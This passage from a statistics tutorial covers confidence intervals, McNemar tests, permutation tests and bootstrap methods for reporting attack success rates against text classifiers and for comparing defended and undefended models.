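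Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard (2021) compared 55 methods in *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion*, counting misses above and below separately. A 95% interval should miss on each side about 2.5% of the time, but the Wald interval is badly lopsided, and a modified Wilson interval is lopsided in the opposite direction. This matters when only one limit is of interest, as when a developer says that an attack breaks "at most 5%" of reviews. Gillibert and colleagues recommend mid-P, a variant of Clopper-Pearson that counts only half the probability of the exact result observed, which makes the interval a little narrower. They reserve the ordinary version for comparing a result with a fixed theoretical value under controlled conditions.

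With a few hundred texts, the intervals from these methods differ in width by about half a percentage point. An evaluator only needs to choose Wilson or Clopper-Pearson before the run and name the choice in the write-up.

### When no text breaks, or every text does

If an attack breaks 0 of 100 attacked reviews, the observed ASR is 0%, but the true ASR may be higher. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* opens with the same count in a hospital example, where none of 100 low-risk heart patients kept on ordinary wards without monitoring came to harm. That result suggests the risk is low but doesn't show that it is zero.

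If the true ASR is p, each text survives with probability 1 − p, and all n survive with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 2.95% for n = 100. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula for small trials of new treatments in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*.

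The "rule of three" simplifies the equation (1 − p)^n = 0.05 to p = 3/n, which is easy to calculate mentally. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. For 100 reviews with no events, the upper limit is 3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and advise using it for samples above 30.

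This one-sided limit puts the whole 5% risk of error at the top, since the true value can't be below zero. The usual two-sided intervals allow only 2.5% there, so their upper limits are higher.

| Method, for 0 broken of 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Wald | 0% |
| Rule of three, one-sided | 3.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | 2.95% |
| Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | 3.6% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 3.7% |
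| Adjusted Wilson, two-sided | 4.6% |

When every text breaks, the rule of three gives a lower limit. For 157 of 157, that limit is 1 − 3/157, or 98.1%, while the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is 97.7% to 100%. The rule of three is one-sided, so a write-up should state whether its limit is one-sided or two-sided. The rule applies only when all the texts break or none do. For 1 broken of 100, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.03% to 5.4%.

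Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to red-team tests, in which testers try to make a chat model produce harmful output. If none of the 520 harmful prompts in one widely used test set succeeds, the one-sided upper limit is 0.57%, or about one prompt in 174. With a true success rate of 1%, all 520 prompts would fail only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. It is weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%, which would produce a clean result 59.4% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 299 prompts for a true rate of 1% and nearly 3,000 for 0.1%.

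If an attack on a defended sentiment classifier fails on all 100 reviews tested, its true success rate could easily be 1%, because an attack with that rate would fail on 100 reviews in a row 37% of the time.

Kaur also warns against counting the wrong unit. The safety report for Claude 2, a chat model from the AI company Anthropic, gives 4 problem cases among 328 prompts, for which the exact interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. (The Wald interval would be 0.03% to 2.41%.) But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report does not say how many of those were harmful. The interval therefore applies to prompts rather than to the individual responses that users receive. For a text attack, the unit is the attacked text. A search that tries 1,000 versions of each of 100 reviews and finds no successful attack has a result of 0 out of 100. Versions of the same review are far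 from independent, so entering the result as 0 out of 100,000 would wrongly shrink the upper limit from 3% to 0.003%.

Zero successes in 100 attempts is also weak evidence of robustness if the attack would have failed against any model. Kaur compares how often a test procedure succeeds against an unsafe model and against a safe one. If the rates are 90% and 10%, a single failure is nine times as likely with the safe model. If both rates are 90%, a failure doesn't help distinguish the models. Before reading much into 0 of 100, an evaluator should run the same attack on an undefended classifier to confirm that it works.

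### The number of attacked texts is itself random

One objection to using n = 157 in the formulas is that they treat n as fixed, when it would vary from sample to sample. The evaluator chose to sample 200 texts, and 157 is the number the classifier labeled correctly. Another sample of 200 would typically give between about 145 and 168.

The usual answer is to condition on the number of attacked texts and consider how the ASR would vary among samples that also had 157 of them. In such samples, the attacked texts are still random draws from the pool of correctly labelled texts, so the formulas hold. An interval that covers the true ASR at least 95% of the time for every possible number of attacked texts also does so when that number varies.

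Conditioning on the number of texts attacked makes sense because that number affects the precision of the estimate but depends only on clean accuracy, so it carries no information about the ASR. Statisticians call such a quantity ancillary, and *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) illustrates the idea with an example B. L. Welch published in 1939. Someone draws two numbers at random from a range that is 1 wide and whose centre is unknown. If the numbers are close together, the centre could be almost anywhere within half a unit of them. If they are 1 and 2, they must be the ends of the range, so the centre is exactly 1.5. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) uses the values 1 and 2 to show that an error rate averaged over samples that did not occur can be misleading about the sample that did. Likewise, if a poor classifier had left only 40 texts to attack, a reader would want to know the uncertainty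 for a sample of 40.

Welch himself drew the opposite conclusion, because conditioning gives a less powerful procedure on average over all possible samples. The dispute makes little difference for an ASR, because a large-sample calculation that treats both 128 and 157 as random gives the same standard error as the Wald formula, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/157). Gillibert and colleagues expect some benefit from sample sizes that vary between experiments, since the variation should smooth out sudden falls in coverage like the one between 591 and 592.

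The bootstrap is the main alternative. It draws 200 texts at random from the 200 in the sample, allowing repeats, recalculates the result, and does this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because each round draws from all the sampled texts, the number attacked varies as it would in reality. For a single ASR, this brings no advantage. Gillibert and colleagues found that the simple forms of the bootstrap are about as biased as the Wald interval. And if the attack succeeded on every text it tried, every round gives 100% and the interval has no width.

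The bootstrap is useful when the result is not a simple proportion. The fixed typo pattern described earlier broke 40 of 900 correctly labelled reviews and repaired 25 of the other 100, so accuracy fell by 15 reviews, or 1.7% of the original 900. Formulas for a proportion don't apply to this figure, because the repaired reviews were not among those 900 and the result would be negative if repairs outnumbered breaks. The bootstrap can still give an interval by resampling whole reviews, keeping each review's labels from before and after the edit together. It also works for averages, such as the number of queries per text. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1, which also combines several counts into a ratio, were too narrow in tests of up to 100 questions. The method is therefore safer with several hundred texts than with fifty.

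### Which interval to use

| Result to report | Suitable interval |
|---|---|
| ASR, with some texts broken and some not | Wilson, with n = attacked texts |
| Accuracy drop from a search attack | Wilson, with n = all sampled texts |
| No text broken, or every text broken | Clopper-Pearson, stating whether it is one-sided |
| A claim that needs coverage of at least 95% | Clopper-Pearson |
| A check by hand on more than 40 texts | Adjusted Wilson |
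| Accuracy drop from a fixed edit | An interval for paired differences |
| A ratio or average with no formula of its own | Bootstrap over all sampled texts |

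## Testing two conditions on the same reviews

Separate confidence intervals for two success rates are a poor guide to whether the rates differ. Suppose attack A breaks 540 of 900 reviews (60%) and attack B breaks 504 of the same 900 (56%). The Wilson intervals overlap, running from 56.8% to 63.2% for A and from 52.7% to 59.2% for B. This overlap doesn't show that the 4-point gap is due to chance, because each interval allows for a sample with unusually easy or hard reviews. Both attacks ran on the same sample, so easy reviews would have raised both rates together. A paired test removes most of this shared variation.

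### The table of paired outcomes

The evaluator sorts the 900 reviews into four groups.

| | B breaks the review | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breaks the review | 450 | 90 | 540 |
| A fails | 54 | 306 | 360 |
| Total | 504 | 396 | 900 |

Of the n = 900 reviews, both attacks break a = 450, only A breaks b = 90, only B breaks c = 54, and neither breaks d = 306. A's success rate is (a + b)/n and B's is (a + c)/n. Subtracting B's rate from A's cancels a, so the difference is (b − c)/n = 36/900, or 4.0 points. Only the 144 discordant pairs, the reviews that exactly one attack breaks, contribute to it.

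The two success rates alone don't reveal b and c, so the evaluator needs the saved outcome for every review.

### A coin toss for each discordant pair

The null hypothesis of McNemar's test is that attacks A and B break the same share of reviews in the whole pool. Reviews that both attacks break add equally to the two shares, so the shares are equal only if reviews that A alone breaks are as common as reviews that B alone breaks. Under this hypothesis, each discordant pair is like a fair coin toss, equally likely to be a review that only A breaks or one that only B breaks.

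Write m for the number of discordant pairs, b + c. In m tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads averages m/2 with a standard deviation of √m/2. For 144 tosses these are 72 and 6. A alone broke 90 reviews, which is 18 more than expected, or three standard deviations. In general,

z = (b − m/2)/(√m/2) = (b − c)/√(b + c)

Here z = 36/12 = 3.0. A normal distribution produces a value at least that far from zero, in either direction, 0.27% of the time, so p is about 0.003.

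Like the intervals for a single rate, the calculation assumes that the reviews are independent of one another.

### Where the gain comes from

An unpaired test would treat the results as two separate samples of 900. The pooled rate is 58%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.58 × 0.42 × 2/900) = 2.33 points, and the 4-point gap is 1.72 standard errors. That gives p = 0.09, compared with p = 0.003 from the paired test on the same 900 reviews.

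The two tests give different results because the attacks tend to succeed on the same reviews. If A's successes were independent of B's, about 0.60 × 0.56 = 33.6% of the reviews, or 302, would be broken by both attacks. The actual number was 450, because a review that is easy for one attack tends to be easy for the other. With independent successes, there would have been about 439 discordant pairs instead of 144, and McNemar's z would have been 36/√439 = 1.72, the same as in the unpaired test. A net lead of 36 reviews is much less likely to arise by chance from 144 discordant pairs than from 439.

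In terms of standard errors, the variance of the difference between two rates is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance:

[0.60 × 0.40 + 0.56 × 0.44 − 2 × (0.50 − 0.60 × 0.56)]/900

The 0.50 is the share of reviews that both attacks broke. The standard error is 2.32 points without the covariance term and 1.33 with it. Two separate samples would need about three times as many reviews per attack to match the smaller standard error.

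Medical studies often pair two similar patients, who have much less in common than two attacks on the same review, so pairing narrows the confidence interval less. *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses* simulated studies that match each treated patient with a similar untreated one. When patient characteristics were correlated, intervals that ignored the matching were 14% to 17% wider than paired ones. In the attack example, the unpaired interval would be 75% wider.

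A paired test can also give a larger p-value than an unpaired one. In the earlier example, where the random-edit control broke 510 reviews and the attack broke 540, the paired p-value ranged from two in a billion to 0.27, depending on how many reviews both broke. An unpaired test would give 0.15 whatever the overlap. The larger paired p-value is correct when the overlap is as small as possible, because the two then succeed on largely different reviews, and the sample's mix of reviews could easily have favoured one of them.

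### Fixed edits

A fixed edit gives the same kind of table, with "before the edit" and "after the edit" in place of the two attacks. The test is informative here because a fixed edit can change labels in both directions, whereas a search attack always leaves one discordant count at zero. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly. After an edit, it gets 60 of those wrong but 42 of the other 100 right, so accuracy falls from 90.0% to 88.2%. The 102 changed labels give z = 18/√102 = 1.78 and p = 0.07. An edit with no net effect would produce a change at least this large about 7% of the time, so the evidence that this edit lowers accuracy is weak.

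Flips can be common in both directions. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, tested four AI models that answer multiple-choice questions about breast X-rays. In one task the models graded breast density, and in the other they chose the standard assessment category, called BI-RADS, that a radiologist would give the image. The researchers reworded the questions, or shuffled the answer options and added fillers, and then counted how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

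| Model, task and change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, BI-RADS, shuffled options | 1,685 | 431 | −24.8 points | yes |
| InternVL3, BI-RADS, shuffled options | 81 | 701 | +13.4 points | yes |
| InternVL3, density, shuffled options | 813 | 763 | −1.0 point | no |
| Qwen2-VL, density, reworded question | 156 | 235 | +1.8 points | yes |

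The last two rows show why we should compare the net change with the number of flips. Shuffling the options flipped 1,576 of InternVL3's density answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. By chance alone, the two directions would typically differ by about √1,576, or 40 answers, so a difference of 50 is unremarkable. Rewording the question flipped 391 of Qwen2-VL's answers, and the difference was 79, about four times the 20 typically expected by chance.

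In the second row, a change meant to test robustness raised accuracy from 7.7% to 21.0%. Counting only right-to-wrong flips would have made the change look harmful.

McNemar's test counts only changes in correctness. Shuffling the options changed 99% of Qwen2-VL's BI-RADS answers, but only 171 of several thousand went from right to wrong or wrong to right. Most of the other changes replaced one wrong answer with another. This can't happen with a two-label sentiment classifier, because changing a label always either creates a mistake or corrects one.

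### Four versions of the test

The formula for z is approximate because it uses the normal distribution, which is continuous, for the number of heads, which can only be a whole number. Statisticians have three other ways to compute a p-value from b and c.

The continuity-corrected version moves the two counts slightly closer together before using the normal distribution:

z = (|b − c| − 1)/√(b + c)

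The exact version uses the coin-toss probabilities directly. If k is the smaller of b and c, it adds up the probabilities of k or fewer heads and doubles the sum to count both directions:

p = 2 × Σ C(m, i)/2ᵐ, summed from i = 0 to i = k

If b and c are equal, p is 1.

The mid-p version adds half the probability of the observed split to the full probability of more extreme ones. After doubling, the result is the exact p-value minus C(m, k)/2ᵐ, or 1 minus half of that term if b and c are equal. Lecture slides from NTNU (2018), a Norwegian university, explain that when the null hypothesis is true, a p-value should ideally be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives an average of 0.5. Exact p-values for counts average more than that, and the mid-p version brings the average to 0.5.

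The uncorrected version is called asymptotic because it becomes accurate as the number of discordant pairs grows. The table compares all four versions on the example and on a slightly closer result with the same number of discordant pairs.

| Version | p for 90 against 54 | p for 84 against 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 0.0027 | 0.046 |
| Mid-p | 0.0027 | 0.046 |
| Exact | 0.0035 | 0.055 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.0035 | 0.055 |

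The asymptotic and mid-p versions of McNemar's test give nearly the same p-values, as do the exact and continuity-corrected versions. Choosing one group over the other doesn't matter for the original result, but it determines whether the closer result is significant, even with 144 discordant pairs.

With very few flips the versions differ more. Suppose that every discordant pair favours the same attack.

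| Flips, all one way | Asymptotic | Mid-p | Exact | Continuity-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.248 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.074 |
| 6 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.041 |

A p-value below 0.05 requires at least four flips in the asymptotic version, five in mid-p and six in the other two. With m flips one way and none the other, the asymptotic z is √m, which first exceeds 1.96 at m = 4. The exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, the chance that m fair coin tosses all land the same way, and the mid-p value is half of that.

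### How often each version raises a false alarm

Textbooks traditionally recommend the asymptotic test for large samples and the exact test for small ones. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked this advice by calculating how often each version gives a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. They covered 9,595 scenarios, combining 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs, 101 values for the shared success rate and five strengths of association between the two outcomes. For each scenario they worked through every possible table, so their results contain no simulation error.

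They also included a fifth test, the exact unconditional test. Unlike the coin-toss argument, which treats the number of discordant pairs as fixed, this test covers every table that n pairs could produce. Its p-value is the largest over all possible rates of discordance, and computing it requires specialised software.

| Test | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Scenarios above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
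| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 5.4% | 29% |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.6% | none |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | none |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | none |
| Exact unconditional | 3.7% | 4.95% | none |

A test with a 5% threshold should give false alarms close to 5% of the time. The exact test averaged only 2.0%. This strictness makes it miss more real differences. When the true rates differed by 25 points, the asymptotic and mid-p versions needed 42 and 43 pairs on average to reach 80% power, while the exact and continuity-corrected versions needed 49 and 50.

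The exact test is strict because only a few p-values are possible. With ten discordant pairs, a 9–1 split gives p = 0.02 and the next possible split, 8–2, gives p = 0.11, so a 5% threshold has the same effect as a threshold of about 2%.

Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact and continuity-corrected versions. They generally recommend mid-p, or the asymptotic version for anyone who can accept a false-positive rate that is often slightly above 5%. In one real trial they use as an example, 161 cancer patients received further treatment after a stem cell transplant. Sixteen patients gained a complete response and six lost one. The asymptotic and mid-p versions give p-values of 0.033 and 0.035, and the exact and continuity-corrected versions give 0.053 and 0.055.

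The best argument for the exact test is that its false-positive rate cannot exceed 5%, whatever the number of discordant pairs. Mid-p can exceed that limit. With exactly eight discordant pairs, a 7–1 split counts as significant under mid-p, which gives a false-positive rate of 7.0%. With exactly seven, the rate is 1.6%. The number of discordant pairs varies from sample to sample, and mid-p's average rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios. That average is what matters for most evaluators, but anyone who wants the 5% limit to hold for every possible number of discordant pairs still has a reason to use the exact test.

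The scenarios stop at 100 pairs, but attack evaluations often use several hundred. The highest mid-p rate rose from 4.7% in samples of up to 30 pairs to 4.95% in samples of 65 to 100, so it may slightly exceed 5% in larger samples, which would be harmless.

### The stricter versions in 2026 papers

Researchers still use the versions that Fagerland and colleagues advise against. Nam and colleagues used the exact test. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested whether software that detects AI-written text works better when it can also see the paper under review. They used the continuity-corrected version for 25 or more discordant pairs and the exact version for fewer. Software defaults may be part of the reason, since statsmodels, the Python library they used, runs the exact test by default and applies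 the continuity correction if the user switches to the normal approximation.

Three papers are too few to show how common the practice is, but they show when it matters. It probably changed no conclusions in the first two. Nam and colleagues had so many flips that all four versions would lead to the same conclusion, and Saha and colleagues reported no p-value just above 0.05. The stricter versions give larger p-values, so results that are significant under them would generally remain significant under mid-p.

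The third paper, *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), compared an AI model with human raters as judges of recorded customer-service calls. Six kinds of deliberate damage to the recordings and eight quality scores gave 48 comparisons, each with at most eight recordings. Seven differences were significant using intervals that treated the two judges' results as independent, but only two were significant using the exact McNemar test, both with splits of 8–0.

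The other five had splits of 5–0 or 4–0. The mid-p version makes the three 5–0 splits significant too, for a total of five, and the asymptotic version makes all seven significant. The results disappeared because the exact test needs at least six flips to reach significance, not because of the pairing. In each of the seven comparisons, one judge never detected the damage, so there was no overlap for a paired test to use. Sayyad and colleagues reasonably call the individual differences hypotheses to confirm, since some of 48 comparisons may look significant by luck. But an evaluator worried about this should correct for the number of comparisons rather than rely on the strictness of the exact test.

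Mid-p is a good default for most attack evaluations. In Python, with SciPy's `binom`, the p-value for the example is `2*binom.cdf(54, 144, 0.5) - binom.pmf(54, 144, 0.5)`, where 54 is the smaller discordant count and 144 is the total of both discordant counts. In a spreadsheet, it is `2*BINOM.DIST(54,144,0.5,TRUE)-BINOM.DIST(54,144,0.5,FALSE)`. The evaluator should choose the version of the test before seeing the results, because picking the smallest of four p-values would raise the false-positive rate.

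### An interval for the difference

McNemar's p-value doesn't show how large the difference is, so it needs a confidence interval beside it. In their paper on *NLPStatTest*, a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020) note that two systems almost never perform exactly equally, so a large enough test set will make any difference significant.

The simplest interval is again the Wald interval. With D = (b − c)/n, it is

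D ± 1.96 × √[(b + c)/n − D²]/√n

For the two attacks, (b + c)/n is 0.16 and D² is 0.0016. The standard error is √(0.1584/900) = 1.33 points, and the interval runs from 1.4 to 6.6 points. A is probably the better attack, but its advantage could be anywhere from slight to substantial. For the fixed edit, the accuracy drop is 1.8 points, and the same formula gives an interval from −0.2 to 3.8 points. The edit may not reduce accuracy, or it may reduce it by nearly 4 points.

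The paired Wald interval has the same weaknesses as the Wald interval for a single rate. It runs from 0 to 0 if the two attacks break exactly the same reviews, and it can extend past 100 points. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* (Newcombe, 1998) reports the coverage of ten methods for 9,100 combinations of true rates and sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs. The 95% Wald interval contained the true difference only 85% of the time on average, and almost never in the worst case. That worst case probably had so few discordant pairs that nearly every sample gave a zero-width interval.

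Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, propose a simple adjustment, which adds one to each discordant count and two to the total before applying the Wald formula. They report that it performs as well as the best available methods. With 91, 55 and 902 in place of 90, 54 and 900, the interval still runs from 1.4 to 6.6 points. PSI AIMS, a group of statisticians in the drug industry, misprints the formula in its guide *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, adding one to the count of pairs in which both conditions succeed instead of to the second discordant count.

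Newcombe's preferred simple method starts from the two Wilson intervals. Let l₁ and u₁ be the distances from A's success rate down to its lower Wilson limit and up to its upper one, and let l₂ and u₂ be the same distances for B. The limits for the difference are

D − √(l₁² − 2φl₁u₂ + u₂²) and D + √(u₁² − 2φu₁l₂ + l₂²)

Here φ is the correlation between the two attacks' outcomes, with a small downward correction:

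φ = (ad − bc − n/2)/√[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

If ad − bc is positive but less than n/2, φ is 0. If ad − bc is negative, the formula omits the n/2. The two attacks succeeded or failed on mostly the same reviews, so φ is 0.67. The lower distance for A is 3.24 points and the upper distance for B is 3.21, so the lower limit is 4.0 − 2.6 = 1.4 points. The upper limit is 6.6. In Newcombe's calculations, this method's coverage averaged 97% and never fell below 90%.

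Tango's interval applies the Wilson method to paired data, using the standard error that each candidate difference implies. The arithmetic is too long to do by hand, but the R package that *Paired contrasts* documents can calculate the interval.

The table compares the four methods on the two attacks and on a small invented trial from PSI AIMS, in which 46 patients took both a drug and a placebo. Fifteen responded only to the drug and six only to the placebo.

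| Interval, in percentage points | Two attacks, 900 reviews | Drug trial, 46 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.40 to 6.60 | 0.9 to 38.3 |
| Bonett-Price | 1.38 to 6.60 | −0.1 to 37.6 |
| Newcombe | 1.39 to 6.60 | 0.3 to 37.0 |
| Tango | 1.40 to 6.65 | 0.04 to 37.7 |

With 900 reviews and 144 discordant pairs, the choice makes no practical difference. In the trial, the asymptotic McNemar test is just significant (p = 0.0495), but the Bonett-Price interval includes zero. PSI AIMS note that Tango's interval always agrees with the asymptotic test, so the two work well together for anyone who wants the interval and p-value to agree.

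Statisticians don't fully agree on which interval is best. According to *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function* (2021), Tango recommended his own interval for large differences and methods by Newcombe for small ones. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes a later comparison in which Tango's interval was among the best at every sample size. The sources agree that the plain Wald interval is the weakest. An evaluator without special software can use the Bonett-Price interval, which takes hardly any more work than Wald.

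### Permutation tests

McNemar's test and these intervals apply only to yes/no outcomes. Attack papers also compare averages, such as the number of queries per review or the share of words changed. A permutation test works for these averages.

Suppose two attacks, A and B, both break the same five reviews, and B uses 300, 120, 80 and 50 more queries than A on four of them but 30 fewer on the fifth. On average, B uses 104 more. If the attacks were interchangeable, the two query counts for each review would have been equally likely to be the other way round, which would reverse the sign of the difference. Five reviews allow 2⁵ = 32 equally likely combinations of signs, and in four of them the average difference is at least 104 in either direction. The p-value is therefore 4/32, or 0.125.

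With hundreds of reviews there are too many combinations to list, so a computer tries perhaps 10,000 at random. The p-value is the share of these in which the difference is at least as large as the one observed. Analysts usually add one to both the count and the total so that the p-value is never zero.

A permutation test on success rates would add nothing to McNemar's exact test. It swaps the two attacks' results on each review with probability one half. A swap has no effect if both attacks broke the review or both failed. On a discordant pair, where only one attack succeeded, it credits the success to the other attack. McNemar's exact test assumes the same 50% chance for each discordant pair, so the two tests give the same p-value, apart from random error in the permutation test. For the 900 reviews, about 35 of 10,000 rounds of random swaps would give a difference of 4 points or more.

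Comparing query counts also requires a choice between the mean and the median. The counts are often skewed, because most reviews break quickly and a few use up the entire budget. Zhu and colleagues recommend comparing medians when the differences are skewed, because a few extreme values can dominate a mean. The median is suitable for comparing attacks on a typical review, but someone who pays for each query should test the mean even if the data are skewed, because the total cost depends on it. The evaluator also has to decide how to count failed attacks. Leaving them out would make an attack that breaks only the easy reviews look more efficient than it is, so one option is to count each failure at the number of queries the attack used before it stopped.

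### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval instead of a p-value. It resamples whole reviews, like the bootstrap for a fixed edit, and keeps both attacks' results for each review together.

For the two attacks, the paired bootstrap would give almost the same interval as the Wald formula, 1.4 to 6.6 points, because the resampled differences have the same standard error. Resampling each attack's results separately would wrongly discard the pairing and widen the interval to about −0.6 to 8.6 points, which includes zero. Like the Wald interval, the bootstrap interval has zero width if the attacks broke exactly the same reviews.

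As with a single rate, the bootstrap is mainly useful for measures that have no formula, such as the difference between two average query counts. It can also handle grouped results. Sayyad and colleagues had eight quality scores for each recorded call, so they resampled whole calls, keeping each call's scores together. An evaluator who attacks several reviews of the same film can similarly resample whole films, provided the sample contains many films.

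## Comparing defended classifiers, several attacks and published tables

McNemar's test needs the same reviews under both conditions. This is easy to arrange when two attacks target one classifier, but harder when one attack targets two classifiers, such as one with a defence and one without, because the two correctly classify different reviews before the attack. The two attack success rates (ASRs) then have different denominators, and the difference between them reflects both the defence and the change in reviews.

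### A lower success rate without a better classifier

Suppose an evaluator runs the same attack against both classifiers on a sample of 1,000 reviews.

| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 930 | 850 |
| Broken by the attack | 465 | 391 |
| Right before and after | 465 | 459 |
| ASR | 50.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 46.5% | 45.9% |

In this sample, the defended classifier gives fewer correct labels than the undefended one, with or without an attack. Clean accuracy falls by 8 points and accuracy under attack by 0.6 points. The ASR also falls by 4 points, which on its own would suggest a modest success for the defence.

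In an extreme hypothetical case, a worthless defence only makes the classifier mislabel, before any attack, 80 of the 465 reviews that the attack would have broken anyway. The attack now breaks 385 of 850 reviews, so the ASR drops to 45.3%, while accuracy under attack stays at 46.5%. Real defences may do some of this, since reviews close to the line between positive and negative are easy to mislabel and easy to break.

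*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) leaves out texts the classifier got wrong before the attack, for the usual reason of keeping clean accuracy from confounding the results. The reason is sound, because a poor classifier's ordinary mistakes then don't count as successes for the attack. But clean accuracy still determines which texts remain in the denominator.

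Published tables contain reversals like the one above. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven defences for BERT, attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews for each. Under TextFooler, the defence DNE had a lower ASR than the defence TA-VAT (68.2% against 69.7%) but also a slightly lower accuracy under attack (28.0% against 28.2%). These figures imply that DNE labelled about 880 of the sampled reviews correctly before the attack and TA-VAT about 930. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) reports another case, on a set of commonsense questions, in which a defence called PGD lowered the ASR from 19.43% to 18.77% but also lowered accuracy under attack from 48.24% to 48.01%. The differences in accuracy under attack amount to only two reviews in the first case and about three questions in the second, so neither table shows which classifier is better,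 although the ASR alone would favour DNE and PGD.

The names of the measures are also confusing. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports "adversarial accuracy", which it defines as 100 minus the ASR. By that measure, the defended classifier in the example improves from 50% to 54%, even though its accuracy under attack falls.

### Scoring both classifiers on the same reviews

To make a fair comparison, the evaluator needs each review's outcome under both classifiers. Suppose the 1,000 reviews divide as follows.

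| Undefended classifier | Defended: wrong at first | Defended: broken | Defended: survives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first | 50 | 12 | 8 | 70 |
| Broken | 85 | 310 | 70 | 465 |
| Survives | 15 | 69 | 381 | 465 |
| Total | 150 | 391 | 459 | 1,000 |

There are three reasonable ways to compare the classifiers, and on these counts they disagree.

| Measure | Undefended | Defended | Change in points, with 95% interval |
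|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, all 1,000 reviews | 46.5% | 45.9% | −0.6 (−3.1 to 1.9) |
| ASR on the 830 reviews both got right | 45.8% | 45.7% | −0.1 (−2.9 to 2.7) |
| ASR on each classifier's own reviews, bootstrap | 50.0% | 46.0% | −4.0 (−6.9 to −1.1) |

Accuracy under attack restores the pairing for every sampled review, because each classifier's label is either still correct after the attack or not. On 84 reviews only the undefended classifier is still correct, and on 78 only the defended one is. McNemar's test on these 162 discordant pairs gives p = 0.64. Accuracy under attack is the best main measure for choosing between two classifiers, since it counts every correct label that remains after the attack.

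Accuracy under attack should be reported beside clean accuracy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and the errors they cause do little harm. Together, the two figures give a rough estimate of how common attacks must be for a defence to help overall. In the IMDB table of Li and colleagues, the defence SAFER lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 91.5% and raised accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 39.5%. If attackers edit a random share of the reviews, SAFER gives more correct labels overall once that share passes about 2%. In the invented example, the defence would give fewer correct labels whatever the share, because both of its figures are lower.

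Wang and Lin apply the same reasoning to whole models. They excluded large language models from their benchmark because those models had lower clean accuracy on some of its datasets, which they argued would make a low attack success rate misleading.

The second measure, ASR on the reviews that both classifiers got right, tests only whether the defence makes a correctly labelled review harder to break. Here it does not, since the attack broke 70 of the 830 shared reviews only without the defence and 69 only with it. Most of the apparent 4-point gain came from the 100 reviews that the defended classifier newly mislabels, 85 of which the attack had broken on the undefended one. But the shared set leaves out those 100 reviews, so this measure doesn't count the errors the defence introduced. The set also shrinks and changes each time the evaluator adds another classifier.

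*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) faces the same problem with models that check factual claims, because the original model often gave no readable answer. When each model's accuracy covered only its own readable answers, a retrained model scored 2.11 points lower than the original on one dataset. On the 469 claims that both models answered, the difference was −1.07 points, with an interval from −3.60 to 1.46 and p = 0.51. The paper also reports accuracy with unreadable answers counted as errors, which is the counterpart of accuracy under attack.

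The paired bootstrap gives a correct interval for the published measure because each round recalculates both ASRs with their own denominators. The interval excludes zero, so the fall in ASR is probably not due to chance. The fall is still not evidence that the defence works, because fragile reviews would drop out of the denominator in another sample too.

Treating the two ASRs as results from separate samples would be wrong here, because most of the reviews are the same. *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval* (Mohammed, 2026) gives the variance for separate samples as p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂. Using that formula here produces an interval from −8.6 to 0.6 points, much wider than the bootstrap's. The formula is suitable for comparing two papers that attacked different random samples.

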